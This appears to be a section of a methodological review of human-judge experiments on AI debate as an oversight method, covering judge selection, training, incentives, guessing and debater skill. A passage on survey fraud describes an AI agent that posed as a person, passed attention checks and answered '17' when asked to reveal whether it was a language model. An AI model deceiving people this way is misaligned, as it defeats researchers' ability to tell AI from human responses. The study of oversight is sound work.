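The most direct way to select judges is a pretest, in which candidates judge debates on questthat will not appear in the main experiment. The pretest needs an answer key and a fair number of questions. On 24 questions, someone whose true accuracy is 80% will score more than 8 percentage points above or below that about one time in three. A pretest with the same debaters as the main experiment may favor candidates who have merely learned those debaters' habits.

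Agreement with other judges needs no answer key. Irving and Askell hoped for filters of this kind in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, since nobody will have a key for the questions that oversight is ultimately for. Whether agreement works depends on how often the other judges are right. Suppose their majority is right with probability q, and a candidate with accuracy p makes errors independently of theirs. On two-option questions, the candidate agrees with the majority with probability

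pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If the majority is right with probability q, the gap between two candidates' rates of agreement with it is (2q − 1) times the gap in their accuracy. When the majority is right 90% of the time, a candidate who is 20 points more accurate than another will have an agreement rate 16 points higher. When the majority is right less than half the time, the more accurate candidate will agree with it less often, and the filter will remove the better candidates.

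In Carro and colleagues' experiments with real participants, majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after them. Selecting judges who agreed with the majority's first answers would therefore have favoured the misinformed. Selecting them by agreement with the majority's final verdicts would have favoured accurate judges, but only weakly, since a 20-point difference in accuracy would have produced a 5-point difference in agreement.

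Averaging also hides how much the other judges disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a paper on AI systems that grade summaries of code and programmers' notes on their changes, warns that when human raters disagree, scoring the AI graders against a pooled human label often makes them appear to match or surpass people. An experimenter who ranks human judges by agreement should compare each judge with the majority of the others, and look separately at the questions on which those others were nearly unanimous.

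A judge is well calibrated when their confidence matches their accuracy, so that they are right on 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence. Calibration has to be read alongside accuracy, because a judge who says "60%" every time and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but not much use. It is still worth measuring, because untrained people can badly misjudge their own ability. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, asked 254 Czech speakers which of two passages a person had written. Those who received no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident.

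Reasoning tests measure general traits, such as skill with abstract puzzles or the habit of checking a first intuition. Milička and colleagues cite one study in which nonverbal reasoning predicted how well people recognised AI-written text, and another that linked cognitive reflection to detecting AI-made text, images and audio. Neither task involves two advocates trying to win. Someone good at puzzles can still skim a debate or trust the wrong speaker.

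### The judges of Khan and colleagues

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the largest human study of debate between AI systems, used several of these methods. The study gave language models short stories that the judges could not read. Either two models debated a question about the story, or one model acted as consultant. A program marked which quotations came from the text. The stories were science fiction, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, so prior knowledge was unlikely to help.

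Khan and colleagues recruited 30 workers through Pareto, a referral-based platform that vetted them for fluent English and strong general reasoning, and paid them $35 an hour throughout. In the first week, the recruits answered 24 training questions, six under each of four protocols. The protocols were static and interactive versions of debate and consultancy. In the static versions the judge read a finished transcript, and in the interactive versions the judge could also ask questions. The recruits saw the right answer after each verdict. The training questions were about magazine articles and were easy, because Khan and colleagues wanted to know whether oversight could carry over from easy questions with known answers to hard questions without known answers.

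In the second week, the recruits judged 24 hard questions about the stories and never learned the answers. Khan and colleagues then removed everyone in the bottom quartile for agreement with the other workers and everyone whose written explanations they had rated low, which left 21 judges. They did not use the answer key for the selection, but when they checked it afterwards, accuracy ranked the workers in much the same way as agreement did. This is reassuring but partly to be expected, because when the majority is usually right, workers who agree with it will usually be right on the same questions. The comparison doesn't show whether agreement in the second week predicted accuracy in later weeks, and that can't be checked for the nine people who had left.

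During the first week, the recruits saw a score based on a quadratic rule, which rewards honest statements of confidence. Many concluded that they could raise it by being as confident as possible every time. Khan and colleagues removed the score and had the 21 judges play a calibration game for an hour or two instead.

The judges then completed five weeks of trial runs, giving 2,362 verdicts, or more than 100 each, on seven batches of questions. They took the main test of 47 questions only after these runs, again without feedback. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60% on a separate batch of 24 questions. Interactive debate was no more accurate than static debate. In static debate, the judges were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

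Khan and colleagues read every transcript that had led to a wrong verdict. In 67% of the failed debates, the honest debater had chosen poor evidence. Inattention by the judge contributed to 25%, misleading intuition to 5%, a slip in recording the answer to 4% and invalid logic to 2%. A failure could have several causes, so at most 36% involved a mistake by the judge. Since 12% of debates went wrong, flawless judges could have gained about 4 points, which would put the protocol limit for these debaters at roughly 92%. This estimate depends on classifications by readers who already knew the answers, and an exceptional judge might have seen through some of the poorly argued debates. Even so, the results suggest that the participant shortfall was small, and that a harder reasoning test would have screened for invalid logic, one of the rarest faults.

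### What selected judges show about unselected ones

The 88% accuracy on debates supports the possibility claim more than the deployment claim. The cut from 30 judges to 21 probably matters less than it seems to. If the nine people removed had only guessed, all 30 would still have averaged about 77% on debates, so the cut can account for at most 11 points. The study sets no similar limit on the effect of the vetting used to recruit the 30, or of the more than 150 practice verdicts per judge, because nobody without that vetting and practice judged the same debates.

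The closest comparison using unselected judges is the experiment by Carro and colleagues. They recruited 507 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and required only English as a first language and a 95% approval rating on earlier work, which measures reliability rather than judging skill. Those who read a single debate reached 57.6%. The 30-point difference from Khan and colleagues' result can't be attributed to selection and training, because the questions, debaters and evidence also differed. Khan and colleagues' debaters could quote a hidden text, with the quotations verified by a program, while Carro and colleagues' debaters had nothing similar.

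Khan and colleagues also conclude that debate is robust to variation in the skill of the judge. Their AI judges varied widely in ability, and their human judges differed less from one another in debate than in consultancy. But the human judges had all passed the same vetting and the same cut, so the small spread among them doesn't show how well a weak judge would do in debate. This would be easy to test with static debates. A second group, without screening or practice, could read the same finished transcripts, and any difference in accuracy would be due to the judges alone.

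### Why the screening questions must be separate

Khan and colleagues tested their judges on different questions from the ones used to select them. Reusing the selection questions can make lucky judges look skilled. Suppose 40 judges answer 25 questions each, and all have a true accuracy of 60%. Their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the ten highest scorers will average about 72%. An experimenter who presents these ten as skilled judges with 72% accuracy would overstate their accuracy by 12 points, because they would average about 60% on new questions.

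Judges usually do differ, so selection has some real effect as well. The expected accuracy on new questions is

group average + r × (screening score − group average),

where r is the share of the variation in screening scores that comes from real differences between judges. The table assumes that true accuracy varies between judges with a standard deviation of 6 points, except in the first row. This makes r about 0.27 with 25 screening questions and 0.6 with 100.

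| Invented case | Top ten of 40 on the screening questions | The same ten on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judges all equal, 25 screening questions | 72% | 60% |
| Judges differ, 25 screening questions | 74% | 64% |
| Judges differ, 100 screening questions | 70% | 66% |

A longer screen selects better judges, though their scores on it are lower, because luck has less effect on the results. Testing the selected judges on a separate set of questions keeps luck in the selection out of the reported result, although some of the ten will still have been selected by luck. Luck can also inflate statistics about the best performers in a finished study, such as the score of 90% or more that each judge in the top half reached in the debates of Michael and colleagues.

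Selecting judges can also bias comparisons between protocols. If experimenters keep the judges who did best in debates and then compare debate with consultancy on the same data, lucky answers inflate the debate scores but not the consultancy scores. If the data already exist and nobody set aside screening questions, a partial remedy is to choose the judges on the odd-numbered questions, report their accuracy on the even-numbered ones, then swap the halves and average the two results.

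Selecting people after the main data are in is safer when the rule ignores the outcome, but the rule can still remove a larger share of one group than another. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, compared ordinary people with "super-recognisers", who have exceptional ability to recognise faces. They excluded anyone who failed more than two of five simple checks in which an object appeared in place of a face. In the first experiment, which involved no training, this removed 27 of 90 super-recognisers (30%) and 26 of 149 ordinary participants (17%). This unequal filtering could explain part of any difference between the remaining groups. Experimenters should report how many people each rule removed from each condition.

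### How much training, and when to stop

Whether to use novices or trained judges depends on the claim being tested. Testing the deployment claim requires judges with the training an employer would actually give, while testing the possibility claim requires judges who have trained until they stop improving. One experiment can serve both purposes if it keeps the data from the early trials, since every trained judge starts as a novice. The screening then has to come after those trials, or the novices will already be a select group.

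A fixed amount of training is easy to run and describe, but it favours whichever protocol people learn fastest. Reading a debate may take ten trials to get used to, while learning to cross-examine a consultant may take fifty. Training until performance levels off is fairer, but the experimenter has to define "levels off" with care. Suppose training stops once a judge gets at least nine trials right in a block of ten. A judge whose true accuracy stays at 70% will do this in about 15% of blocks, and so has a better than even chance of passing within five blocks without learning anything.

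A learning curve, which plots accuracy against trial number, avoids the need for such a rule. A common form for it is

accuracy after t trials = P − (P − S) × e^(−t/T),

where S is the starting accuracy, P is the plateau and T is the number of trials it takes to close about 63% of the distance between them. The experimenter fits the three numbers to the data. In the following invented example, two groups of judges each use a different protocol.

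| Trials | Protocol 1 | Protocol 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 58% | 65% |
| 11–20 | 68% | 68% |
| 21–30 | 75% | 68% |
| 31–40 | 79% | 68% |
| 41–50 | 81% | 69% |
| 51–60 | 83% | 68% |

Both groups average 67% over the first 30 trials, so the protocols would look equal in an experiment that ended there and reported only the average. The curves show that Protocol 1 is hard to learn. Its judges started at 50% and improved toward a plateau of 85%, with T equal to 20 trials. Judges using Protocol 2 reached their plateau of about 68% almost at once, so more practice of the same kind would not help them. Even over all 60 trials, Protocol 1 would average 74%, 11 points below its plateau.

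A single judge's learning curve is too noisy to interpret, since a block of ten trials has a standard error of about 13 points at 80% accuracy. Pooling 40 judges reduces this to around 2 points but hides how individuals learn. If each person improves suddenly but at a different moment, the average still rises smoothly. Each judge also needs the questions in a different random order, because otherwise a run of easy questions looks like learning. Researchers should leave judges who give up out of the whole curve or show them separately, since the average rises when the weakest leave, even if nobody improves.

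In the study by Khan and colleagues, accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% from the first trial batch to the main test. This is consistent with the judges having reached a plateau after the initial training. But the questions, prompts and debating models changed between batches, so the judges may have kept improving while the material got harder.

The level at which judges plateau also depends on how they were trained. The protocol's limit is at least that high, and better instruction might raise the plateau. Feedback seems to matter. In an experiment by Milička and colleagues, participants judged 17 pairs of passages without instruction in what to look for. Those who were told after each pair whether they had been right became more accurate, and their confidence came to match their accuracy much better, while the group without feedback kept its misplaced confidence. Judges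 who practise without feedback may therefore plateau well below the level they could reach.

### Superforecasters and superjudges

The hope of finding unusually good judges comes from research on forecasting. Irving and Askell drew an analogy with the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who predicted world events much better than their peers and than many professionals. These "superforecasters" kept their lead for years, whereas a group that had only been lucky would have fallen back towards the average, like the ten judges in the first row of the screening table. Their methods could be described, and the forecasters improved with practice and improved further in teams. A short training in probability helped even ordinary forecasters, and the benefit was still measurable one to two years later. Irving and Askell hoped that a similar programme could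 find, train or assemble "superjudges".

The main weakness of the forecasting analogy is that a debater who trains against a judge will look for whatever that judge gets wrong, while world events do not adapt to the forecaster. If some judges consistently outperformed others, that would therefore support the possibility claim but not the robustness claim.

The analogy is useful only if judging skill also carries over between subjects. Irving and Askell noted that expertise often doesn't, and that expert political forecasters may even do worse than non-experts, but they thought the ability to evaluate arguments might transfer where knowledge does not. In the study by Khan and colleagues, judges trained on magazine articles went on to do well with science fiction, but there was no untrained group to compare them with, so the study can't settle whether the skill carried over.

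Super-recognisers offer a more direct test, in a different skill. Gray and colleagues chose people with very high scores on at least three tests with real faces, typically two standard deviations above the mean, then asked them to spot AI-generated faces. Without training, they identified 41% of the fakes, compared with about 30% for ordinary people. Their ability carried over to a related task, but they still missed most of the fakes. In an earlier study that Gray and colleagues cite, super-recognisers had no advantage with deepfake videos, which suggests that the skill transfers only narrowly.

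Gray and colleagues also gave separate samples of super-recognisers and other people about five minutes of training. They showed them typical flaws in generated faces, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and gave feedback on ten examples. The trained samples did better than the untrained ones, by about the same amount in both groups. Super-recognisers should have gained less if they had already been relying on those flaws, so selection and training seem to have improved different things. An experimenter looking for the protocol limit would want both. However, earlier attempts to train people on fake faces had mixed results, and learning one generator's flaws may stop being useful when a better generator appears. Judges who train on one debating model face the same risk, so their final test should include a model they did not see in training.

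Researchers could test for carry-over in debate by giving the same judges questions in two subjects and correlating their scores, but a short test is easy to misread. With 25 questions per subject and the spread of ability assumed in the screening table, even perfect carry-over would produce a correlation of only about 0.27, because most of the variation in both scores would be luck. A researcher who found 0.25 might conclude that skill in one subject hardly matters in another, when the correlation between judges' true abilities would be about 0.9. With 100 questions per subject, perfect carry-over would produce a correlation of about 0.6, which is much easier to tell from zero.

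## Effort, incentives and attention

A judge who scores badly may be unable to follow the arguments or may not be trying. Training can help a judge who misunderstands a debate, but not one who doesn't read it. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two, so the experimenter has to collect other evidence.

| Evidence | Judge who tries but cannot tell | Judge who is not trying |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Long enough to read the material, and longer on hard questions | Too short for reading, or much the same on every question |
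| Comprehension checks | Knows what each side claimed but may miss what follows from it | Does not know what each side claimed |
| Same question shown twice | Usually gives the same verdict, right or wrong | Repeats the earlier verdict about half the time on two-option questions |
| Pattern of errors | Errors fall mostly on hard questions, and other judges make the same ones | Errors fall equally on easy and hard questions |

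In Carro and colleagues' debates, the two sides could write up to 600 words between them. That takes two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so a verdict after 30 seconds cannot rest on the whole debate. Speed is still an imperfect sign of carelessness. One of the two high scorers whom Bowman and colleagues excluded was probably a gifted speed-reader, and a strict minimum time might have removed that person as careless. Slow answers are even harder to interpret, because the judge may have been reading something else in another window.

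Repeated questions allow a rough estimate of how often people guess. If a judge guesses on a share g of two-option questions, independently each time, and otherwise always gives the same answer, then two verdicts on the same question agree with probability

½ + ½(1 − g)².

Agreement of 82% would therefore imply that g is 20%. Judges who remember their earlier answers will look more careful than they are, and judges who try but are unsure will look as if they are guessing. The experimenter should also swap the order of the options, or someone who always picks A will appear perfectly consistent.

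The pattern of errors can show whether judges are trying if the experiment includes a few debates that any attentive reader would judge correctly. A judge who gets 95% of those right and 55% of the hard ones is trying. Accuracy well below chance, like that of Carro and colleagues' participants before they read the debates, is also a sign that people are thinking, even if their reasoning is wrong.

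Tests of ability don't separate skill from effort, because doing well on them takes effort too. In the chat experiment in *Confirmation bias*, accuracy correlated weakly with scores on a numeracy test (0.25) and a syllogism test (0.15). Reasoning skill could explain these correlations, but so could a willingness to concentrate for an hour. People may also stop trying because a task is too hard for them. A more direct test is to give some judges a stronger incentive to be right and see whether their accuracy improves.

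### Rewarding honest confidence

A proper scoring rule scores stated probabilities so that people do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Many natural rules lack this property. Suppose a judge's score is the probability they placed on the right answer. A judge who is 70% sure would average 0.58 by saying so and 0.70 by claiming to be certain, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

For the New York University debates, Michael and colleagues used the rule

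score = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally places on the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Scores are never positive, and the best possible score is zero. In the table, the careful judge asks for two more rounds and is right 90% of the time.

| Judge | Score when right | Score when wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at once, says 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
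| Guesses at once, says 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 | −1.74 |
| Careful, says 90% | −0.25 | −3.42 | −0.57 |
| Careful, says 99% | −0.11 | −6.74 | −0.78 |
| Careful, says 70% | −0.61 | −1.84 | −0.74 |

The careful judge does best by reporting 90%, and reporting one's true belief is best at any level of confidence. A judge who believes q and reports p has an expected score of q log₂(p) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − p), which is highest when p equals q. The penalty for extra rounds does not depend on p, so it does not change this result. It is meant to make judges stop when another round is unlikely to teach them much. For a judge at 90%, another round is worth the penalty if it justifiably raises confidence by about two percentage points.

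Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancy. The consultancy judges would have done better by answering 50% at the start and stopping. They were right 74% of the time, and reporting 74% confidence every time would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty for extra rounds and about −1 after it. The remaining loss came from confidence that did not match accuracy. Because a log score heavily penalizes even a few confident errors, it is a useful second measure alongside the percentage correct.

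The scoring rule motivated judges only as much as they wanted to score well. Michael and colleagues ranked them on a leaderboard but paid them by the hour, regardless of score. In a quarter of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round, and Michael and colleagues suspect that judging another round took time and effort that their rule did not count. Leaderboards can also encourage gambling, since a judge in fifth place may need a lucky run of bold answers to finish first. Participants also have to understand the scoring rule, and many of Khan and colleagues' recruits did not understand the one used in their study.

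### A bonus with no detectable effect

In Study 1, a chat experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested whether the prospect of money improved judging. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. Participants gave a first answer with a probability, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly beforehand, so a participant who always deferred to it would score 75%.

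The experiment tested two changes in a two-by-two design. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Within each half, some participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus and the others did not. This design also makes it possible to test whether either change works better when combined with the other.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversations to 71% after them. The model's own accuracy was 75%, and chance would not easily explain the gap. Participants ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the model was wrong, and the totals imply that they were right in about 82% of the cases where it was right. Compared with always accepting the model's answers, they gained about 9 percentage points by correcting its mistakes and lost about 13 by rejecting its correct answers.

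Reading arguments for both sides had no detectable effect on overall accuracy (73%, against 69% without them), but it did help on the questions where the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that second comparison in advance, so it should be tested again. Knowing about the bonus had no detectable effect on accuracy, on confidence in the right answer or on how far people moved towards the model's view.

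The bonus is too weak a test to show that participants were already trying their hardest and that the shortfall was one of ability, because a participant could earn it without judging anything correctly. Recchia and colleagues showed each participant's conversations to GPT-3.5, told it to imitate the person's way of questioning, and gave it 72 new questions of the kind it normally got right 75% of the time. The participant earned £6 if the imitation raised that figure by at least 10 percentage points.

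A participant could therefore judge all four questions correctly and earn no bonus, because the conversations did not help the model. Participants who wanted the bonus had no obvious way to pursue it, and nobody earned it. The participant who came closest had particularly long conversations and raised the model's score to 84.9%. Even someone who thought the chance of success was one in ten would have valued the bonus at only 60p, on top of a guaranteed £18.16.

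The estimate was also imprecise. With about 96 people in each group and four answers per person, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is roughly 6 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement of 4 or 5 points.

A better test would pay judges for each correct answer, or according to a proper scoring rule, and would first check whether the money changed their behaviour. If paid judges spend no longer on the questions and send no more messages, the incentive has failed to raise effort, and the result can't show what more effort would achieve. If they work visibly harder but do no better, lack of effort is a much less likely explanation. Recchia and colleagues partly did this in their second study, paying one wave of participants $15 for each correct answer.

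### How guessing dilutes a result

Inattention also makes protocols look more alike than they are. If judges guess on a share g of two-option questions and have accuracy a on the rest, the experimenter observes

(1 − g)a + g/2.

Suppose attentive judges would reach 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy, the figures from the New York University study, and that 30% of all verdicts are guesses. Observed accuracy would then be 74% with debate and 67% with consultancy. A reader might conclude that debate can achieve at most 74%, even though guessing alone lowered its accuracy by 10 points.

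The difference between the protocols shrinks from 10 points to 7. The sample needed to detect a difference with a given probability grows with the inverse square of that difference, so this change alone doubles the required sample. Accuracies closer to 50% also vary more by chance, which raises it by another 27%. Altogether, the experimenter needs about 2.6 times as many verdicts as with attentive judges.

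Guessing can create a false difference in accuracy between two protocols if participants guess more often under one of them, while equal guessing only shrinks a real difference. Suppose attentive judges are right 80% of the time under both protocols and guesses are right half the time. If people guess on 10% of questions under the first protocol and 40% under the second, because the second is longer and duller, the observed accuracies will be 77% and 68%. That 9-point gap may be a real advantage in deployment, since bored employees guess too, but it does not reflect the quality of the arguments.

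An experimenter who knows g can solve the formula for a. In practice g is uncertain, and the estimate of a depends heavily on it. With an observed accuracy of 74%, a guessing rate of 20% implies that attentive verdicts were right 80% of the time, while a guessing rate of 40% implies 90%. The correction also does not recover the lost statistical power.

### Participants who hand the task to a chatbot

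Guessing usually lowers accuracy, but a participant who secretly asks a chatbot may raise it. If judges would score 50% unaided, but one verdict in ten comes from a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the measured baseline rises to 54.5% and any protocol compared with it looks less helpful. Within the protocol, the chatbot's answers make people look like better judges than they are. Hiding a story from the judge offers little protection if the story is old enough to be in the public domain, because the chatbot may have been trained on it. Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 had probably seen their stories in training.

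Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that the usual safeguards would do little against a determined cheat. He built an AI agent that completed whole surveys as an invented person, with plausible reading times and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, questions with an obvious right answer that show whether a respondent is reading. When told to type 17 if it was human and the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time.

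This proves that such cheating is possible, but not that it is common. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that an agent that completes a survey from a link it was given has not yet created an account on a managed platform, built up a credible history and escaped the platform's own monitoring. They also distinguish both kinds of agent from people who only get help with some answers. They disclose that one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

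Estimates of actual use vary with the platform and with what researchers count:

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asher and colleagues | Pasted or outsourced answers in three Prolific studies, 2025 | About 9% of 928 participants |
| Xu and Malkin | Suspected chatbot use in written answers, 2025 | Under 10% on Prolific, over 80% on Mechanical Turk |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed any of five tests for AI agents | 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk |
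| Sehgal and colleagues | Chatbot help visible in the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers | 1% of 712,930 submissions |

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) has the best calibrated of these tests, because the researchers also gave them to 211 people in person. Only 2.4% of those people failed, so the 6% failure rate on Prolific is not far above the false-alarm rate. Several other popular tests wrongly flagged more than 16% of real people. One agent, whose designer knew the tests in advance, was never detected, but each survey cost it $6.23 to complete and paid $1.

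The direct observations of AI use come from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), who matched workers' donated chat histories with their Prolific records in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The 1% estimate may be too low for oversight experiments, because workers used ChatGPT more often on longer and better-paid tasks, and most oversight experiments are both. Most of the workers also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers did not have.

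Multiple-choice verdicts do not prevent AI use either, since about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other bounded answers. Where the instructions visibly prohibited AI, workers still received payment for all 60 assisted submissions that researchers had decided on.

Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) found in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* that participants who outsourced their answers outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. An experimenter who selects the top scorers as promising judges may therefore be selecting for cheating. The paper's simulations suggest that undetected cheating at this level can shrink effects by 10% and increase the required sample size by up to 30%.

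Keystroke records are a better defence against AI-written answers than checking whether the answers sound machine-written. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that text detectors easily caught simple chatbot use but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent. Prevention has had mixed results. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reported no suspected AI use among 50 Prolific participants who were asked to avoid it, though use on Prolific was already low. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but lowered the quality of the data. For a small panel of expensive judges, supervised sessions or screen recordings are probably worth the effort.

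### Excluding people without biasing the sample

Removing careless participants reverses some of the dilution, but every exclusion rule also removes people who were trying. The psychologist Justin Sulik, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, points out that even people making a real effort can briefly lose attention. He also blames researchers for long, dull and poorly paid surveys. These problems are easier to fix before the study than after it.

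The number of people an attention-check rule excludes depends greatly on the sample and the check. *Social validation of post-treatment outcomes of adults who stutter* used questions such as whether participants swim across the Atlantic to work, and 2.7% of its 1,141 respondents failed. In *Does 'When' really feel more certain than 'If'?*, participants had to find instructions inside passages of text. Only 35.8% passed all three checks, so a rule requiring a perfect record would have excluded almost two-thirds of the sample.

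In an invented example, 30 of 100 judges guess on everything and the other 70 are attentive, with an average accuracy of 84%. An attention check removes 24 of the guessers and 7 of the attentive judges. If those seven are typical of the attentive judges, observed accuracy rises from 74% to 81%, much closer to the attentive judges' 84%. If they are the weakest readers, with an accuracy of 60%, the attentive judges who remain average 87%. In that case the check also selects for ability, and the sample no longer represents attentive people in general.

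Excluding suspected AI users can also change the makeup of the sample. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey in which people who were newer to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to report using AI to write answers. On a politically charged question, excluding suspected AI users could therefore shift the result even if every remaining judge was attentive.

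A check before random assignment removes the same kinds of people from every condition, but a check during the task may not, because the protocol can affect who fails. Recchia and colleagues decided in advance to replace anyone who averaged less than two minutes a question or made more than three errors on questions about the instructions. Participants who had to read two extra arguments would have reached two minutes more easily, so the two-minute minimum was probably more lenient for them. The difference is unlikely to have mattered much here, because the median was about seven minutes a question.

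An alternative to excluding participants who fail an attention check is to correct them and keep them in the study. In *Examining Emailed Feedback as Boosters After a College Drinking Intervention*, participants who fail a check see a message asking them to read carefully, and must give the right answer before they continue. The researchers chose this because each participant in their long study was too valuable to lose, as judges are after weeks of training. The first answer, given before any correction, still measures attention.

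How strictly to exclude participants depends on the claim. An experimenter looking for the protocol's limit can exclude freely, provided that separate questions measure the accuracy of those who remain. An experimenter making a claim about deployment can fairly exclude only people whom an employer could also exclude. For example, the experiment can drop participants who fail a weekly check if a company could dismiss reviewers for the same reason, but otherwise it should include their guesses in the average.

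## The skill of the debaters

A debater's weakness, like a judge's, can be mistaken for a fault in the protocol. In a debate, the honest debater is assigned the correct answer, and the dishonest debater, or liar, is assigned a wrong one. An honest debater who overlooks the best evidence makes debate look worse than it is, and a liar who argues poorly makes it look better.

The Elo system, which chess players use for their ratings, puts numbers on this. Khan and colleagues adapted it to debate by giving each debater one rating for arguing correct answers and another for arguing incorrect ones. If H is the honest debater's rating and D is the liar's, the judge picks the correct answer with probability

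1 / (1 + 10^((D − H)/400)).

Suppose two debaters are equally skilled and arguing for the truth gives an advantage of 200 Elo points. Judges are then right 76% of the time. With the same judges and rules, accuracy falls to 57% if the honest debater is 150 points weaker than the liar, and rises to 88% if the liar is 150 points weaker. Assigning sides at random doesn't fully remove the effect of unequal skill. If two debaters 150 points apart each argue the honest side half the time, accuracy averages 73%, which is 3 percentage points lower than in an even match.

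Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, found a similar pattern with AI debaters and AI judges. Accuracy depended heavily on the rating gap between the two sides, but raising both sides' ratings together had no strong effect.

Better judges can only partly make up for a weak honest debater, because they cannot weigh a quotation that the debater never produced. The protocol limit is defined for a fixed set of debaters, so measuring it with weak debaters gives the limit for those debaters only.

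### Two null results with written arguments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested whether opposing arguments help people who have no time to read a story. They took two-option questions from QuALITY, the collection of short stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. Fourteen writers, chosen from 112 applicants on the freelancing site Upwork, each argued for one option in at most 500 characters and picked up to three supporting quotations. Whenever a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned a bonus of $0.10 if it was correct and $0.50 if it was incorrect, because incorrect answers are harder to defend.

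The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had 90 seconds with the story. On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, judges who saw only the story were right 68.0% of the time. Those who also saw the quotations were right 73.3% of the time, and those who saw both the quotations and the arguments were right 71.7% of the time. Adding the arguments to the quotations also lowered accuracy in the two smaller groups, by about 3 and 5 points.

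More skilful writers might not have changed the result much, because some judges ignored the arguments. Of 91 judges who answered a follow-up survey, 21 said they had done so, either from the start or after finding the arguments misleading. The writers also never saw each other's work, so the judges read two separate arguments instead of an exchange.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a second round. New writers (the paper gives their number as both 10 and 12) wrote replies, each attacking one of the existing arguments. The judges were the best 16 of 32 freelancers in a pilot, and they had five minutes for each judgement. They were right on 74.8% of questions with the story and quotations alone, and on 72.2% after also reading the arguments and replies, a difference that was not statistically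 significant. Under a new bonus scheme that rewarded abstaining when judges were less than 75% sure, they were right on about 83% of the questions they answered, with or without the arguments.

The two-turn study also checked whether poor writing could explain the result. Four of the researchers rated the arguments for four stories from 1 to 10, with two raters for each question, based on whether they could think of anything more convincing. First-round arguments averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for incorrect ones, and the replies averaged 7.9 and 7.1. At least 85% of the replies on each side clearly addressed the opposing argument.

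These ratings make it hard to blame the null result simply on bad writers or a large mismatch between the sides. But they measure how well debaters used a few hundred characters, as judged by people who might have missed the better argument. They can't show what a skilled debater would have achieved by pressing an opponent over several rounds.

### Debates over a hidden story

Michael and colleagues got a positive result with questions from the same collection. Their 19 participants were mostly competitive debaters. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only what the debaters wrote and quoted from it.

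This design, known as information asymmetry, creates a gap in expertise between people of similar ability. Someone who has read one story is an expert on it and can be a non-expert on another, so the experimenter does not need to recruit specialists such as surgeons or lawyers. The judges start without relevant knowledge, and in 91% of debates their opening probabilities were within five points of even.

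Each debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The average story had about 27,700 characters, so the two debaters could quote up to 1.8% of it per round. If a debate went on long enough, the judge would eventually read the story and the gap would disappear. This is one reason Michael and colleagues penalized extra rounds.

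An information gap differs from a reasoning gap. A judge shown the decisive paragraph of a story will usually understand it, but a layperson shown the decisive line of a mathematical proof may not. The design also depends on quotations the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues, who also used it, pointed out that without verified quotations a liar could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. Carro and colleagues hid nothing from their judges, and debate also helped people in their experiment, but they describe earlier results as less consistent without hidden information than with it.

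Judges' accuracy was 84% across 154 debates and 74% across 96 consultancies, all between people (p = 0.04, with a small sample for a difference of this size). The consultant could write twice as much per turn as a debater, so judges in both conditions could read equal amounts in each round. Consultancies revealed more of the story, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5% for debates. Debate judges therefore did better with less of the original text, which suggests that their advantage came from the opponent's scrutiny.

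The judges' practice could also explain the difference between debate and consultancy. Debates began in February 2023, but Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy only in June, when the judges were used to debates and new to consultancy. The pool of participants had also changed by then. The difference was still just significant (p = 0.049) in an analysis that allowed for differences between judges, but that analysis could not remove the effect of practice.

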